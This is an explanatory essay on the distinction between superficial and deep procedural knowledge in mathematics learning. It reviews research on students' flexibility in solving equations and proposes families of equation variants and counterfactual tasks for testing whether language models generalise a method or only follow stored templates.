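# Superficial and deep procedural knowledge as a test of whether language models generalise a mathematical method

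## Superficial and deep knowledge of procedures

In research on mathematics learning, procedural knowledge is knowledge of the sequences of steps and the algorithms that people use to solve problems. Conceptual knowledge is knowledge of concepts and principles and of how they relate to one another. Psychologists and teachers have long disagreed about which should be taught first and whether one leads to the other. How well a person can know a procedure has had much less attention. A student with superficial procedural knowledge carries out the steps of a method by rote, without knowing what they are for or where they stop working. Deep procedural knowledge includes understanding the method's goals, when to use it and its merits compared with other methods.

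The equation 3(x + 2) = 21 shows the difference. The usual school method is to multiply out the bracket, which gives 3x + 6 = 21, then subtract 6 from both sides and divide by 3 to get x = 5. It is quicker to divide both sides by 3 first, which gives x + 2 = 7 and then x = 5. If the equation is changed to 3(x + 2) + x = 21, dividing by 3 first is still valid, but it leaves a third of x on the left and saves no work. A pupil who has learned the quick route only as "divide the number on the right by 3 and take away 2" will again write x = 5, but the correct answer is now 15/4. On the original equation, this pupil and one who understood the shortcut would both write x = 5, so their answers could not distinguish them.

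The same difficulty arises with language models, which now solve many mathematical problems. A correct answer may come from a method that the model can apply generally, or from a template, a stored sequence of steps triggered by the problem's familiar appearance. Researchers who study children met this difficulty first, and their account of what makes procedural knowledge deep grew out of a disagreement over definitions.

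### Hiebert and Lefevre's definitions

Researchers have used several pairs of terms for distinctions like this one. In 1976, Richard Skemp distinguished relational understanding, roughly knowing why a rule works, from instrumental understanding, being able to use it. A decade later, Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished adaptive from routine expertise. According to *Procedural and Conceptual Knowledge* (Star and Stylianides, 2013), the most common terms since the mid-1980s have been conceptual and procedural knowledge, which became widely known through a 1986 book edited by James Hiebert. Many scholars still take their definitions from its opening chapter, by Hiebert and Patricia Lefevre.

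Hiebert and Lefevre described conceptual knowledge as a connected web in which the links are as prominent as the separate pieces of information. A fact is part of this web only if the person who knows it has connected it to other facts. By this definition, a pupil who can state that the equals sign means "the same amount on both sides" has conceptual knowledge once they connect that meaning to something else, such as the reason why one may subtract 6 from both sides of an equation.

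Hiebert and Lefevre divide procedural knowledge into two parts. The first is familiarity with the symbols of mathematics and the syntax for arranging them. A pupil with this knowledge can see that 3x + 6 = 21 is a properly written equation and that 3x + = 6 21 is not, even without knowing what the equation means. The second part consists of rules for solving problems. Hiebert and Lefevre thought that many of the procedures students know are probably "chains of prescriptions for manipulating symbols".

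These definitions treat the two kinds of knowledge unequally. Hiebert and Lefevre defined conceptual knowledge as well connected, which is a merit in any knowledge, but required nothing comparable of procedural knowledge. A reader of the chapter could easily conclude that knowing a concept means understanding it but knowing a procedure only means having memorised it. Later work often defines conceptual knowledge by its connections too. Crooks and Alibali (2014), in *Defining and measuring conceptual knowledge in mathematics*, collected 85 works that define conceptual knowledge, and 55 of them did so at least partly through connections and relationships. Hiebert and Lefevre's definition of conceptual knowledge as a web was the one that other articles cited most often.

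### Knowledge type and knowledge quality

In *Reconceptualizing Procedural Knowledge* (2005), Star called on mathematics education researchers to take a fresh interest in procedures. He argued that the usual terms conflate knowledge type with knowledge quality, a distinction he borrowed from Ton de Jong and Monica Ferguson-Hessler (1996). Knowledge type is what a person knows, either a concept or a procedure, and knowledge quality is how well the person knows it, ranging from superficial to deep. De Jong and Ferguson-Hessler associated deep knowledge with understanding, flexibility, evaluation and critical judgement. Star and Stylianides cite Robert Glaser, who associated superficial knowledge with rote learning, reproduction and inflexibility.

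If type and quality are separate, there are four combinations. Star laid them out in a table and marked where the ordinary use of each term falls:

| Knowledge type | Superficial quality | Deep quality |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Common usage of "procedural knowledge" | ? |
| Conceptual | ? | Common usage of "conceptual knowledge" |

The question marks stand for combinations that the ordinary vocabulary does not cover. A pupil who can recite the definition of the equals sign but cannot apply that definition has superficial conceptual knowledge. Deep procedural knowledge, which Star wanted researchers to study, is a less familiar idea.

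This confusion has affected research. Star and Stylianides found that psychologists and researchers in mathematics education use the words "conceptual" and "procedural" differently. Psychologists mostly mean types of knowledge. In a well-known experiment by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Martha Alibali, asking children to define the equals sign tested conceptual knowledge, and asking them to fill the blank in 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __ tested procedural knowledge. Psychologists scored procedures as right or wrong, so a child who filled the blank correctly was taken to know the procedure. Researchers in mathematics education mostly mean qualities of knowledge. They would probably say that a correct definition of the equals sign shows conceptual knowledge only if the child understands it and hasn't just memorised it. They have used interviews and concept maps (diagrams in which students draw the links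 between ideas) to find out how well students understand concepts. They have done hardly any such work on procedures, because many of them regard procedural knowledge as rote by definition.

Star's view of the definitions seems to have largely prevailed. *Not a One-Way Street* (Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star, 2015) reports some consensus that researchers should define conceptual and procedural knowledge by type. Star is a co-author, so the paper is not a neutral source, but it cites his critics as well as Star in support. Researchers still disagree about whether deep procedural knowledge can exist without conceptual knowledge.

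### What deep knowledge of a procedure contains

Six years earlier, in a short conference paper, *On the Relationship Between Knowing and Doing in Procedural Learning* (1999), Star had considered what deep knowledge of a procedure might consist of. He began with a mismatch in how researchers tested children. They tested knowledge of concepts through conversation and a variety of tasks, and regarded learning as complete when the child understood. They tested knowledge of procedures by watching the child carry one out, and regarded learning as complete when the performance had become automatic. Star suggested that a person can also understand a procedure, and he drew on three earlier accounts of what that might involve.

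Robert Davis wrote in 1983 that students planning how to approach an unfamiliar problem need a stock of techniques, each with a mental label that records what the technique can accomplish and which goals and subgoals it serves. In 1991, Stellan Ohlsson and Ernest Rees proposed that people carry out a procedure with understanding when they check each successive state of the problem against what they know about the task, including the principles of the subject and the purpose of each step. In the oldest account, from 1980, Kurt VanLehn and John Seely Brown wrote that a person can know a procedure as just an ordered list of actions, which they called its surface structure, or can also know the reasoning that turned the procedure's goals and constraints into that list. They compared knowing this reasoning with knowing the details of a design, and called it planning knowledge, a name Star adopted.

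He used these to compile a list of what someone must know to understand a procedure: the order of its steps, their goals and subgoals, the type of situation in which people use it, the constraints that the situation imposes, and any related rules of thumb or common sense. The list is part of Star's account of depth. Hiebert and Lefevre's definition of procedural knowledge covers symbols, syntax and rules for solving problems, and a person could meet it fully without knowing anything about what the rules are for.

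Each item on the list has a simple counterpart in school algebra. In 3x + 6 = 21, the subgoal of subtracting 6 is to leave the term in x alone on its side, and the situation is a linear equation with one unknown. Constraints are clearest when a step goes wrong. To solve x² = 3x, a pupil may divide both sides by x and get x = 3. This is correct but incomplete, because dividing by x is valid only when x is not zero, and x = 0 is also a solution. A pupil who knows only the list of steps has no warning of this constraint, which is part of planning knowledge.

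An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that is sure to reach the answer if carried out correctly, while a heuristic, or rule of thumb, has no such guarantee. For example, "Before multiplying out a bracket, see whether a common factor divides both sides" helps with some equations and wastes time on others. Hiebert and Lefevre's description of procedures fits algorithms well but leaves heuristics out. Star counted heuristics as procedural because of their subject matter. The advice on common factors, for instance, is about what to do and when, rather than a principle of algebra. Using it well also takes judgement, which is a mark of depth. Restricting "procedural" to algorithms therefore excludes much of the knowledge that could show that procedural knowledge can be deep.

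Star (1999), in *Levels of Competence in Procedural Skills*, watched one student acquire heuristics of this kind. Noah was 14 and in eighth grade, and his class had not yet reached equation solving. Star worked with him in four sessions of about 45 minutes over three weeks. He showed Noah a pattern such as x + 7 = 12 and told him to subtract 7 from both sides when he saw a problem like it. Star deliberately gave no reasons, subgoals or order for applying the operations. Before writing anything on a new equation, Noah had to describe aloud all the steps he expected to need, and then he tried to solve it.

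Noah could soon perform the individual operations, but he could not yet solve equations with them. He still had to learn which orders were possible and what each operation was good for. Later he had an algorithm for equations of the form ax + b = c and was fluent in every sub-skill needed for a longer equation with brackets on both sides, but he still could not solve the longer one. He made progress when he learned heuristics and which types of problem each was useful for, and he could plan a route to the solution before starting. Star concluded that giving up algorithms in favour of heuristics was a much more advanced way of approaching equations, and that smooth, automatic performance was a stage on the way there. He was arguing against John Anderson's model of skill learning, which treats automatic performance as the end point.

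### Whether depth requires concepts

Baroody, Feil and Johnson (2007), in *An alternative reconceptualization of procedural and conceptual knowledge*, evaluated Star's proposal and offered their own, which extends his and merges it with other accounts. Like Star, they separate the kind of knowledge from its richness. In their view, conceptual knowledge can be superficial, since a novice's may be in fragments that take time to join up. But they do not think that knowledge of a procedure can become deep while knowledge of the concepts behind it stays shallow or absent. In their account, connections grow with expertise, both within each kind of knowledge and between the two. Crooks and Alibali cite them for the point that people who understand the conceptual basis of a procedure are more likely to extend it successfully to new problems.

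Star (2007) replied in the same issue of the journal with *A Rejoinder Foregrounding Procedural Knowledge*. He accepts that students need both kinds of knowledge, but maintains that a student can know procedures deeply, flexibly and with critical judgement. In his view, these achievements concern procedures exclusively and do not necessarily result from connections to concepts. Star can grant that concepts often or even usually help, since he needs only one clear case to show that depth can sometimes arise without them.

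Noah is a weaker example of such a case than he first appears, because he may have understood some concepts even though Star withheld conceptual instruction. A 14-year-old has already done years of arithmetic and has some idea of what an equals sign means, and the published account reports no separate measure of what Noah understood. He may also have picked up concepts from the practice itself, and there is fairly strong evidence that children do this. In Rittle-Johnson and Alibali's experiment, as Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe it, some children had a very short lesson on a procedure for problems like 6 + 3 + 4 = 6 + __, some had a lesson on the concept of equivalence, and some had no lesson. Children taught only the procedure came to understand the concept better than those with no lesson, and children taught only the concept got better at the procedure.

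Longer studies in the same review fit that result. Michael Schneider, Rittle-Johnson and Star measured middle-school students' conceptual and procedural knowledge of equation solving before and after a three-day course of worked examples. Each predicted gains in the other about equally strongly. The order of practice problems seems to matter, though. Katherine Canobi had primary-school children work through packets of sums in nine ten-minute sessions. Children whose sums were ordered to bring out the underlying principles improved in both kinds of knowledge, while those who did the same sums in random order improved only modestly in procedures and not at all in concepts.

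If practising procedures tends to produce conceptual knowledge, children with deep procedural knowledge but no conceptual knowledge will be hard to find, and Baroody, Feil and Johnson's view will fit most classrooms. That would not show that deep procedural knowledge requires concepts. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues note that measures of procedural knowledge nearly always consist of solving problems, with accuracy as the usual outcome. Such measures show whether a child has a procedure but little about how deeply the child knows it, which is the point in dispute. Their review also cites several studies in which children differ in the relative strength of the two kinds of knowledge, so a high level of one does not guarantee an equally high level of the other.

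Some of the disagreement is about words, because knowing why a step is there can mean two things. It can mean knowing the step's purpose, for example that dividing x² = 3x by x is meant to give a simpler equation. It can also mean knowing the step's justification, which here is that dividing both sides by the same number preserves equality, provided that the number is not zero. Star's list is mostly about purposes. Crooks and Alibali found that 24 of their 85 works define conceptual knowledge as knowing the basis of a procedure, or why it works, and they name Baroody, Feil and Johnson's article as one that includes the rationale for individual steps. Counting that rationale as conceptual makes deep procedural knowledge without concepts impossible, or nearly so, by definition. Not all of Star's own sources support him here, since Ohlsson and Rees's account of what understanding a procedure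 takes includes both the principles of the subject and the purposes of steps.

Star disagrees with Baroody, Feil and Johnson about more than terminology. Suppose a student knows, as a fact about the method, that dividing by x requires a separate check for x = 0, and applies that check reliably in equations of many shapes but cannot explain it. Star would call this deep knowledge of the procedure. Baroody, Feil and Johnson would expect it to fail eventually, on an equation that the principle covers but the student's rule does not. New problems can test which view is right, because the disagreement is about how widely such knowledge applies.

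### What a passed test would show

Suppose that someone passes a demanding test on one method by using it where it works, choosing a better method where there is one, and not using it where it fails. On Star's view, they have shown deep knowledge of that procedure, but an examiner would have to test their knowledge of concepts separately. On Baroody, Feil and Johnson's view, passing is also indirect evidence of conceptual knowledge, because nobody would get that far without it. If the person failed, Star would take it as a sign that they lack some knowledge of the method, perhaps of when to use it, while Baroody, Feil and Johnson would ask whether a weak understanding of a concept caused the failure.

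The revealing result would be a model that passes the test of the method but scores poorly on the concepts. Star's table includes a cell for this combination. Baroody, Feil and Johnson would have reason to doubt the test, because a large enough stock of memorised rules, including rules about when to use other rules, might be enough to pass it. That doubt is a little far-fetched for schoolchildren, few of whom could memorise so much, but it is much more serious for a language model, whose training text may include thousands of worked solutions and much advice about which method suits which problem.

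To get such a result, an examiner has to measure procedural and conceptual knowledge independently. As a working rule, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues say that problems testing procedures should be of a familiar type, while those testing concepts should be relatively unfamiliar, so that the solver has to derive an answer rather than carry out a known procedure. Problems they call near transfer fall in between, with an unfamiliar feature that requires the solver to recognise that a known procedure still applies or to adapt it slightly. It is not always clear which kind of knowledge a problem tests, and Star and Stylianides describe an exercise on fractions that could count as a test of either kind, both or neither.

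Procedural knowledge can be tested without settling this disagreement. Both sides would accept a pass on a sufficiently demanding test as evidence that the examinee knows the procedure well, but they disagree about whether it is evidence of anything more. It is therefore safer to claim that a passing student or model has deep procedural knowledge than to claim that it understands the mathematics behind the procedure. The second claim needs either Baroody, Feil and Johnson's premise or a separate test. That premise is supported by studies of children, in whom practice and understanding tend to grow together, and whether the same is true of language models is a separate empirical question.

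A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by generating a continuation piece by piece. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare models. Contamination means that a model's training data includes those problems or close copies of them, which can let the model score well from memory. Chain-of-thought is the step-by-step working that a model writes out before its final answer.

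## How flexible use of methods is measured in students

Procedural flexibility means knowing several methods for a problem and being able to choose the most appropriate one. Star counts it as a form of deep procedural knowledge, and researchers have worked more on measuring it than on measuring any other form. Many use linear equations. Schools in many countries introduce these at age 12 or 13 with a single standard method, and it is easy to write equations for which another method is shorter.

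The equation 3(x + 1) = 15 is quicker to solve by dividing both sides by 3 first than by the standard method, which starts by multiplying out the bracket. This advantage depends on 15 being a multiple of 3. In 3(x + 1) = 16, dividing first is still valid, but it immediately introduces the fraction 16/3, so it is less clear which method is better.

Star, Tuomela and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring students' procedural flexibility in three countries*, call a method situationally appropriate if it is arguably better than the standard one for a given equation. They chose this cautious term because "better" depends on what the solver wants. One person may want the fewest steps and another the lowest risk of a mistake, while mathematicians often care most about elegance.

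### Three passes over twelve equations

Star and his colleagues tested 791 middle-school and high-school students in Spain, Finland and Sweden. They used the Tri-Phase Flexibility Assessment, which a group led by Xu had published in 2017 and tried out on Chinese students. It has twelve equations, three of each of four types:

| Example | Standard first step | Shorter first step |
|---|---|---|
| 4(x − 2) = 24 | Multiply out the bracket | Divide both sides by 4 |
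| 4(x + 6) + 3(x + 6) = 21 | Multiply out both brackets | Combine the left side into 7(x + 6) |
| 8(x − 5) = 3(x − 5) + 20 | Multiply out both brackets | Subtract 3(x − 5) from both sides |
| (2x − 6)/2 + (6x − 18)/3 = 5 | Find a common denominator | Simplify each fraction |

In the first three types, the shortcut is to treat the bracket as a single quantity. Some versions use fractions or decimals instead of whole numbers.

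The students went through the equations three times. They first had 15 minutes to solve them as quickly and accurately as they could. They then had 20 minutes to write as many different solutions to each equation as possible, with room for up to five. In the last five minutes, they circled the solution they thought was best for each equation. The researchers did not explain what they meant by "different" or "best", because they wanted to see how students understood the words.

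Accuracy was the number of equations, out of twelve, that a student solved correctly with valid working in the first pass. Markers gave no partial credit. To score flexibility, they identified the method used in every solution, usually from its opening steps. A student counted as flexible on an equation only if they had written both a standard solution and a situationally appropriate one, and had circled the appropriate one as best. If they had also used the appropriate method in the first pass, they counted as spontaneously flexible on that equation. Students who produced the appropriate method but missed one of the other two requirements had "potential flexibility".

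If a student multiplies out 4(x − 2) = 24 in the first pass, divides by 4 in the second and circles the second solution, the student is flexible on this equation, but not spontaneously. A classmate who divides by 4 at once and sees no reason to write a longer solution gets credit only for potential flexibility, although they may also know the standard method well.

This requirement can be an obstacle. Ernvall-Hytönen, Hästö and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of strategy flexibility in an abbreviated tri-phase test*, gave a six-equation version of the test to 306 students starting university mathematics in Finland. For 2x² + 4x = 0, 81% of them wrote a short solution, such as taking out the factor x, but only 58% wrote one using a general method such as the quadratic formula. All of the students had been taught the formula, so the other 42% probably didn't think of using it on such an easy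 equation.

### Results by country and age

These are the average numbers of equations, out of twelve, on which each group was correct, flexible and spontaneously flexible:

| Group | Correct | Flexible | Spontaneously flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, middle school | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Finland, high school, basic track | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Finland, high school, advanced track | 7.9 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
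| Sweden, middle school | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Sweden, high school, basic track | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Sweden, high school, advanced track | 7.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Spain, middle school | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Spain, high school, basic track | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Spain, high school, advanced track | 8.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Flexibility was low almost everywhere. Students solved an average of 5.4 equations correctly and were flexible on 1.8, with the three countries weighted equally. Older students did better than younger ones on both measures, except that students in Finland's basic track were no more flexible than its middle school students. Students in the advanced track did better on both measures than those in the basic track.

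Spanish students were the most accurate at every level, mostly by using the standard method. In the advanced track, 68% of them used a situationally appropriate method at least once, compared with 93% in Finland and 94% in Sweden. Spanish students also valued such methods less. When students had written both kinds of solution, those in Spain circled the standard method as best about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth of the time in Finland and Sweden.

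The clearest contrast in flexibility is between groups of similar accuracy. The researchers selected the most accurate fifth of the middle-school students in each country. In Spain, this group solved 8.5 equations, slightly more than the advanced high-school students in Finland and Sweden, but was flexible on only 0.8 equations, compared with 4.3 for the high-school students.

Teaching is a possible but uncertain explanation for this. Star and his colleagues cite research describing Spanish secondary mathematics as centred on applying rules quickly and accurately, with a lot of timed practice. But they recruited schools by convenience, and the middle-school students were in eighth grade in Spain and Finland and ninth grade in Sweden. They warn against reading much into the absolute numbers. Time may also have mattered, since about a third of the Finnish and Swedish students wrote nothing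 for the last three equations, compared with about a quarter of the Spanish students.

### Accurate students at every level of flexibility

Across the whole sample, the correlation between accuracy and flexibility was 0.60, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was about 0.70 in Finland and Sweden but only 0.38 in Spain, and among Spain's advanced high-school students it was too weak to be statistically significant.

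In *Strategy flexibility in university mathematics*, Hästö and Star (2024) used the same data to plot each student's accuracy against their flexibility, which showed a pattern that can't be seen from a single correlation. The points filled a triangle. Highly accurate students had every level of flexibility, and many were inflexible, but almost no students were flexible and inaccurate. Hästö and Star conclude that flexibility involves a deeper kind of procedural knowledge, not just more ordinary skill. A high flexibility score is therefore good evidence that a student can solve equations, but a high accuracy score is only weak evidence that the student is flexible.

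University students show a milder version of this. Ernvall-Hytönen, Hästö and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural flexibility in early university mathematics*, tested 102 students in Finland on four problems with no time limit. Depending on the problem, 65–95% of students answered correctly and 43–71% were flexible. The correlation between the two scores was 0.38. On 4(x + 3/5) = 12, 95% were correct and 71% flexible, so at least 24% got the answer right without meeting the test's standard for flexibility. The students were volunteers, and 19 others who did not finish had done slightly worse on the warm-up questions, so the true levels may be lower.

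The test's design may explain part of the link between the two scores. Both scores use the same equations, and a student who takes the shortcut in the first pass has less arithmetic to get wrong. Ernvall-Hytönen and colleagues (2024) say that accuracy would ideally be measured on problems with no shortcut, but they included none because that would have made the test longer, which matters much less when testing a language model. Problems with no shortcut are one kind of control item, a matched problem on which a given shortcut does not apply or brings no advantage.

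It is less certain that flexibility predicts later success in mathematics. In *Relationship between mathematical flexibility and success in national examinations* (2019), a study of 149 Finnish high-school students, most of the links between flexibility and exam grades disappeared once the researchers controlled for accuracy. In the university study of 46 students, by contrast, flexibility correlated more strongly with course exam scores (0.62) than accuracy did (0.42). But that sample was small, the researchers had removed three outliers from it, and so many students had near-perfect accuracy that accuracy could hardly have predicted much.

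### Methods that students know but do not use

In the three-country study, students were flexible on an average of 1.8 equations but spontaneously flexible on only 0.5. In about seven out of ten cases where students could write the shorter method and considered it the best, they had started with a different one. *Danish third, sixth and eighth grade students' strategy adaptivity* reports a similar result from a similar three-part test of about 2,300 pupils. In every grade, more pupils could offer at least two methods than used a shortcut unprompted.

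Expertise narrows this gap only a little. Star and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Lewis in which undergraduates used the shorter method on 9–12% of equations and mathematicians on about 20%. Hästö and Star describe a similar case from calculus, in which a colleague asked 40 first-year university students in Spain to differentiate log(x²). Of these, 39 used the chain rule, a general method for differentiating one function inside another. Only one first rewrote the expression as 2 log x, which makes finding the derivative almost immediate. Lewis's result does not show that the mathematicians were unaware of the shortcuts they did not use.

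Sticking to the standard method can even be sensible. In *A Complicated Relationship*, Garcia Coppersmith and Star (2022) had 413 American high-school students solve five problems, then solve them again by a different method without looking back at their first solutions. They analysed the cases in which both attempts used either the standard method or a better one, about half of the total. On the first attempt, students were right 85% of the time with the standard method and 70% of the time with a better one. On the second attempt the difference nearly disappeared, at 73% and 76%. The students chose their own methods, so the first result does not prove that shortcuts cause mistakes. Still, a Spanish student who circled the standard method as "best" may have meant that it was the least likely to go wrong, and the scoring would count that judgement as a lack of flexibility.

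In the same experiment, students began with the standard method in 758 of the 1,042 cases analysed. When they had to find another method, they used a better one in 487 of those cases, or 64%. It is hard to tell whether they already knew the better method or worked it out on the spot. In an experiment that Hästö and Star describe, Star and Colleen Seifert taught students which operations they could perform on an equation without giving them an order, much as Star had taught Noah, and had them solve each problem in at least two ways. These students used more varied methods than a control group and were just as good at the standard one, so students can evidently construct methods that nobody has shown them. A newly invented method is better evidence of deep knowledge than a remembered shortcut, which may itself be a template.

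Researchers can also show students a method and ask them to judge it. One question reproduced by Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2020) shows 5(x + 3) + 6 = 5(x + 3) + 2x followed by 6 = 2x. The student has to say what was done and whether it is a very good way to start, acceptable but not very good, or not allowed. Subtracting the whole bracket from both sides is valid and saves a lot of work, but a student who has learned only that brackets must be multiplied out first might well say it isn't allowed. Such questions can detect knowledge that a student would never show when solving equations alone, though recognising a good step is easier than thinking of one.

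### Whether flexibility is a separate kind of knowledge

There is little point in measuring flexibility separately if it is the same as being good at algebra. Schneider, Rittle-Johnson and Star examined this in their 2011 study of equation solving, which also found that conceptual and procedural knowledge predicted gains in each other. *Relations Among Conceptual Knowledge, Procedural Knowledge, and Procedural Flexibility in Two Samples* treated the two kinds of knowledge and flexibility as three latent factors. A latent factor is a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly, so they estimate it from answers to several questions that tend to rise and fall together. According to Shahriar, Ameen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prior knowledge*, both kinds of knowledge at the start of the study contributed to flexibility at the end. This suggests that flexibility grows out of both,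 as Baroody, Feil and Johnson would expect, but it does not show that flexibility is distinct from them, because one measure can predict another even when both measure the same thing.

Teaching experiments are a stronger test because they can show whether flexibility changes when the other kinds of knowledge do not. In 2007, Rittle-Johnson and Star had 70 seventh-grade students learn to solve equations from worked examples over about a week. Some compared two solutions to the same equation side by side, while others studied the solutions one at a time. Those who compared solutions gained more procedural knowledge and flexibility, but the two groups gained about as much conceptual knowledge as each other. In *It pays to compare*, a later study of estimation in arithmetic, Star and Rittle-Johnson note that the 2007 experiment had no delayed test, so it could not show whether the advantage lasted.

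Later work also separated flexibility from procedural knowledge. Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2017), in *Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction*, reviewed five of their classroom experiments. Comparing methods for the same problem helped students in general become more flexible, but it improved conceptual and procedural knowledge mainly among those who already knew something about the topic.

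Another experiment by Star and Rittle-Johnson (2008) studied two other ways of encouraging flexibility, prompting students to find further methods and teaching them several methods directly. *Understanding the development of flexibility in struggling algebra students* cites it among several studies in which students learned alternative methods before they began to use them regularly. Knowing several methods and habitually choosing well among them may therefore develop at different times, even though both are called flexibility.

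Flexibility may also depend partly on the shortcut. In the 2024 Finnish study, students who were flexible on one equation tended to be flexible on the others, and flexibility scores on linear and quadratic equations correlated at 0.63. But scores on the two equations with fractions that simplify correlated at 0.73 with each other and below 0.50 with scores on every other equation. Some students had probably learned to look for fractions that simplify without learning to look for shortcuts in general. Hästö and Star say it is still unclear how far flexibility carries over from one area of mathematics to another.

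### When a practised method gets in the way

The three-phase test mostly measures whether students know the merits of different methods. It is much less informative about whether they know where a method stops working, which is also part of deep procedural knowledge. The standard method solves all twelve equations in the original test, so always using it will never cause a student to get a wrong answer.

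In the 2022 university study, many students solved 2x² + 4x = 0 by taking the shortcut of dividing by x, which lost the solution x = 0. The markers counted the answer as inaccurate but still classed the method as situationally appropriate. The flexibility score did not require correct solutions, so a student could write out the quadratic formula, divide by x as an alternative, circle the incomplete solution as best and be counted as flexible.

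A much older experiment tested both whether people notice a simpler method and whether they notice that their usual one has failed. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a series of studies in which people had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. In a typical problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins gave people several problems in a row that this method solved.

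He then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked them to measure out 20. The practised method still works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 is much simpler. Most people who had done the practice problems used the long method anyway. People who had not done them usually found the short method, so the problem was not hard.

The next change made the practised method fail. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a goal of 25, the method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42. The solution is to fill the 28-unit jar and pour off 3. A slightly altered problem like this, which the original method no longer solves, is a method-breaking variant. Many of the people who had practised the method could not solve this problem, although those who had not practised had little trouble.

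Someone who uses the long method to get 20 units may have decided that looking for a better one isn't worth the effort, much like the students who multiply out every bracket. But this doesn't justify using the familiar method on the last problem, where it gives the wrong amount. Garcia Coppersmith and Star mention a possible explanation from research by Nicole McNeil and Alibali, which is that people who have practised a method a lot tend to notice only the features of a problem that they need to carry it out. Luchins had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems. This helped some of them, but others kept using the long method.

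## Turning the distinction into a test for language models

Luchins's jar problems tested whether people kept using a practised method after it stopped working, and the three-phase equation test measured whether students knew a better method than the standard one. A test of deep procedural knowledge in language models has to cover both, and no existing standard test does. The design below combines parts that researchers developed separately, some for students and some for language models.

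Such a test needs groups of related problems, because a single correct answer usually has more than one possible explanation. In an example from Star and Stylianides, trainee teachers studied a child's method for finding a fraction between two others by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, so that 1/2 and 2/3 give 3/5. A trainee who stated this rule correctly might have worked it out from the child's examples or remembered it from an earlier course. A second question was whether it would be appropriate to teach the rule. One trainee replied that it would be if someone could explain why it works, which made it less likely that this trainee had simply remembered the rule when answering the first question.

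### Four equations and two solvers

Imagine two solvers who both answer 3(x + 1) = 15 correctly by dividing both sides by 3. One is a template-follower, who has stored the steps "divide by whatever stands in front of the bracket, then subtract the number inside it". The other has deep knowledge of the method. This solver knows that the division is there to leave the bracket on its own, that the divisor must not be zero, and that dividing first saves work mainly when the right-hand side divides evenly. Four equations are enough to separate them:

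| Kind of item | Equation | Correct answer | Template-follower | Solver with deep knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3(x + 1) = 15 | 4 | Divides by 3, gets 4 | Divides by 3, gets 4 |
| Same-method variant | 7(x + 2) = 35 | 3 | Divides by 7, gets 3 | Divides by 7, gets 3 |
| Control item | 3(x + 1) = 16 | 13/3 | Divides by 3, gets 13/3 | Has no reason to prefer dividing, gets 13/3 |
| Method-breaking variant | x(x + 1) = 5x | 0 and 4 | Divides by x, gets only 4 | Gets 0 and 4 |

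A same-method variant is an altered problem that the original method still solves. It detects a solver who has memorised the original answer or whose steps work only with particular numbers, but it can't detect the template-follower, because a template with gaps for the numbers also solves 7(x + 2) = 35.

Both solvers should reach 13/3 on the control item, so the examiner has to examine their steps. The template-follower divides first because the equation has a number in front of a bracket, and then has to subtract with fractions. A solver with deep knowledge will often multiply out, which gives 3x = 13 and avoids fractions until the answer. If asked whether dividing first would save work, this solver should say no.

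Dividing x(x + 1) = 5x by x gives x + 1 = 5, so x = 4, but loses the solution x = 0, as it did with x² = 3x. x = 4 alone is the old-method answer, the wrong answer that comes from applying the original method to a method-breaking variant. A solver who knows that the divisor must not be zero will either check x = 0 separately or move everything to one side, which gives x(x − 4) = 0 and both solutions.

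Teachers already use this trap. In *Solving a Simple Cubic Equation*, a school exercise from Illustrative Mathematics, students solve 9x = x³ and then explain whether dividing both sides by x works. The solutions are 0, 3 and −3, and dividing by x loses the 0. Because the trap is so well known, a language model may have learned "never divide by x" as one more stored rule. Test writers can disguise the trap by using a different factor, as in (x − 2)(x + 1) = 5(x − 2), where dividing both sides by x − 2 gives the solution 4 but loses the solution 2.

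The leading models of late 2026 would very probably solve all of these equations. A useful test for them would need families of problems with the same structure but much harder methods.

### The logic of counterfactual tasks

This comparison uses similar reasoning to an influential early study of language models. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) took tasks that models did well and changed a condition that people normally take for granted. When people add numbers, for example, they assume base 10, in which they carry when a column reaches ten. In base 9 they would carry at nine. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example of 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. In both bases, the procedure is to add each column from the right and carry. A model that has learned this general procedure should do about equally well in either base, while one whose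 procedure is tailored to base 10 should do worse in base 9.

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f_w, which turns an input x into an output under a set of conditions w. For addition, x is the pair of numbers and w includes the base. Ordinary benchmarks vary x and keep w fixed, while counterfactual tasks vary w. In the family of equations, 7(x + 2) = 35 changes only the inputs, but x(x + 1) = 5x also changes a condition, because the divisor could now be zero.

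The parallel is not exact, because column addition still works in base 9, whereas dividing by whatever is in front of the bracket fails on x(x + 1) = 5x. But whether a method fails depends on how fully it is stated. "Divide both sides by the same quantity, provided that it is not zero" works for all four equations, and a solver who knows the method in this form knows to check x = 0 separately. A template can fail because it leaves out the condition.

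Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 on 11 tasks, including programming, logic, chess and music. The models did consistently worse under the changed conditions. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but did not close it. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but less common in text. How often a base appears in text therefore seems to have mattered more than how close it is to base 10.

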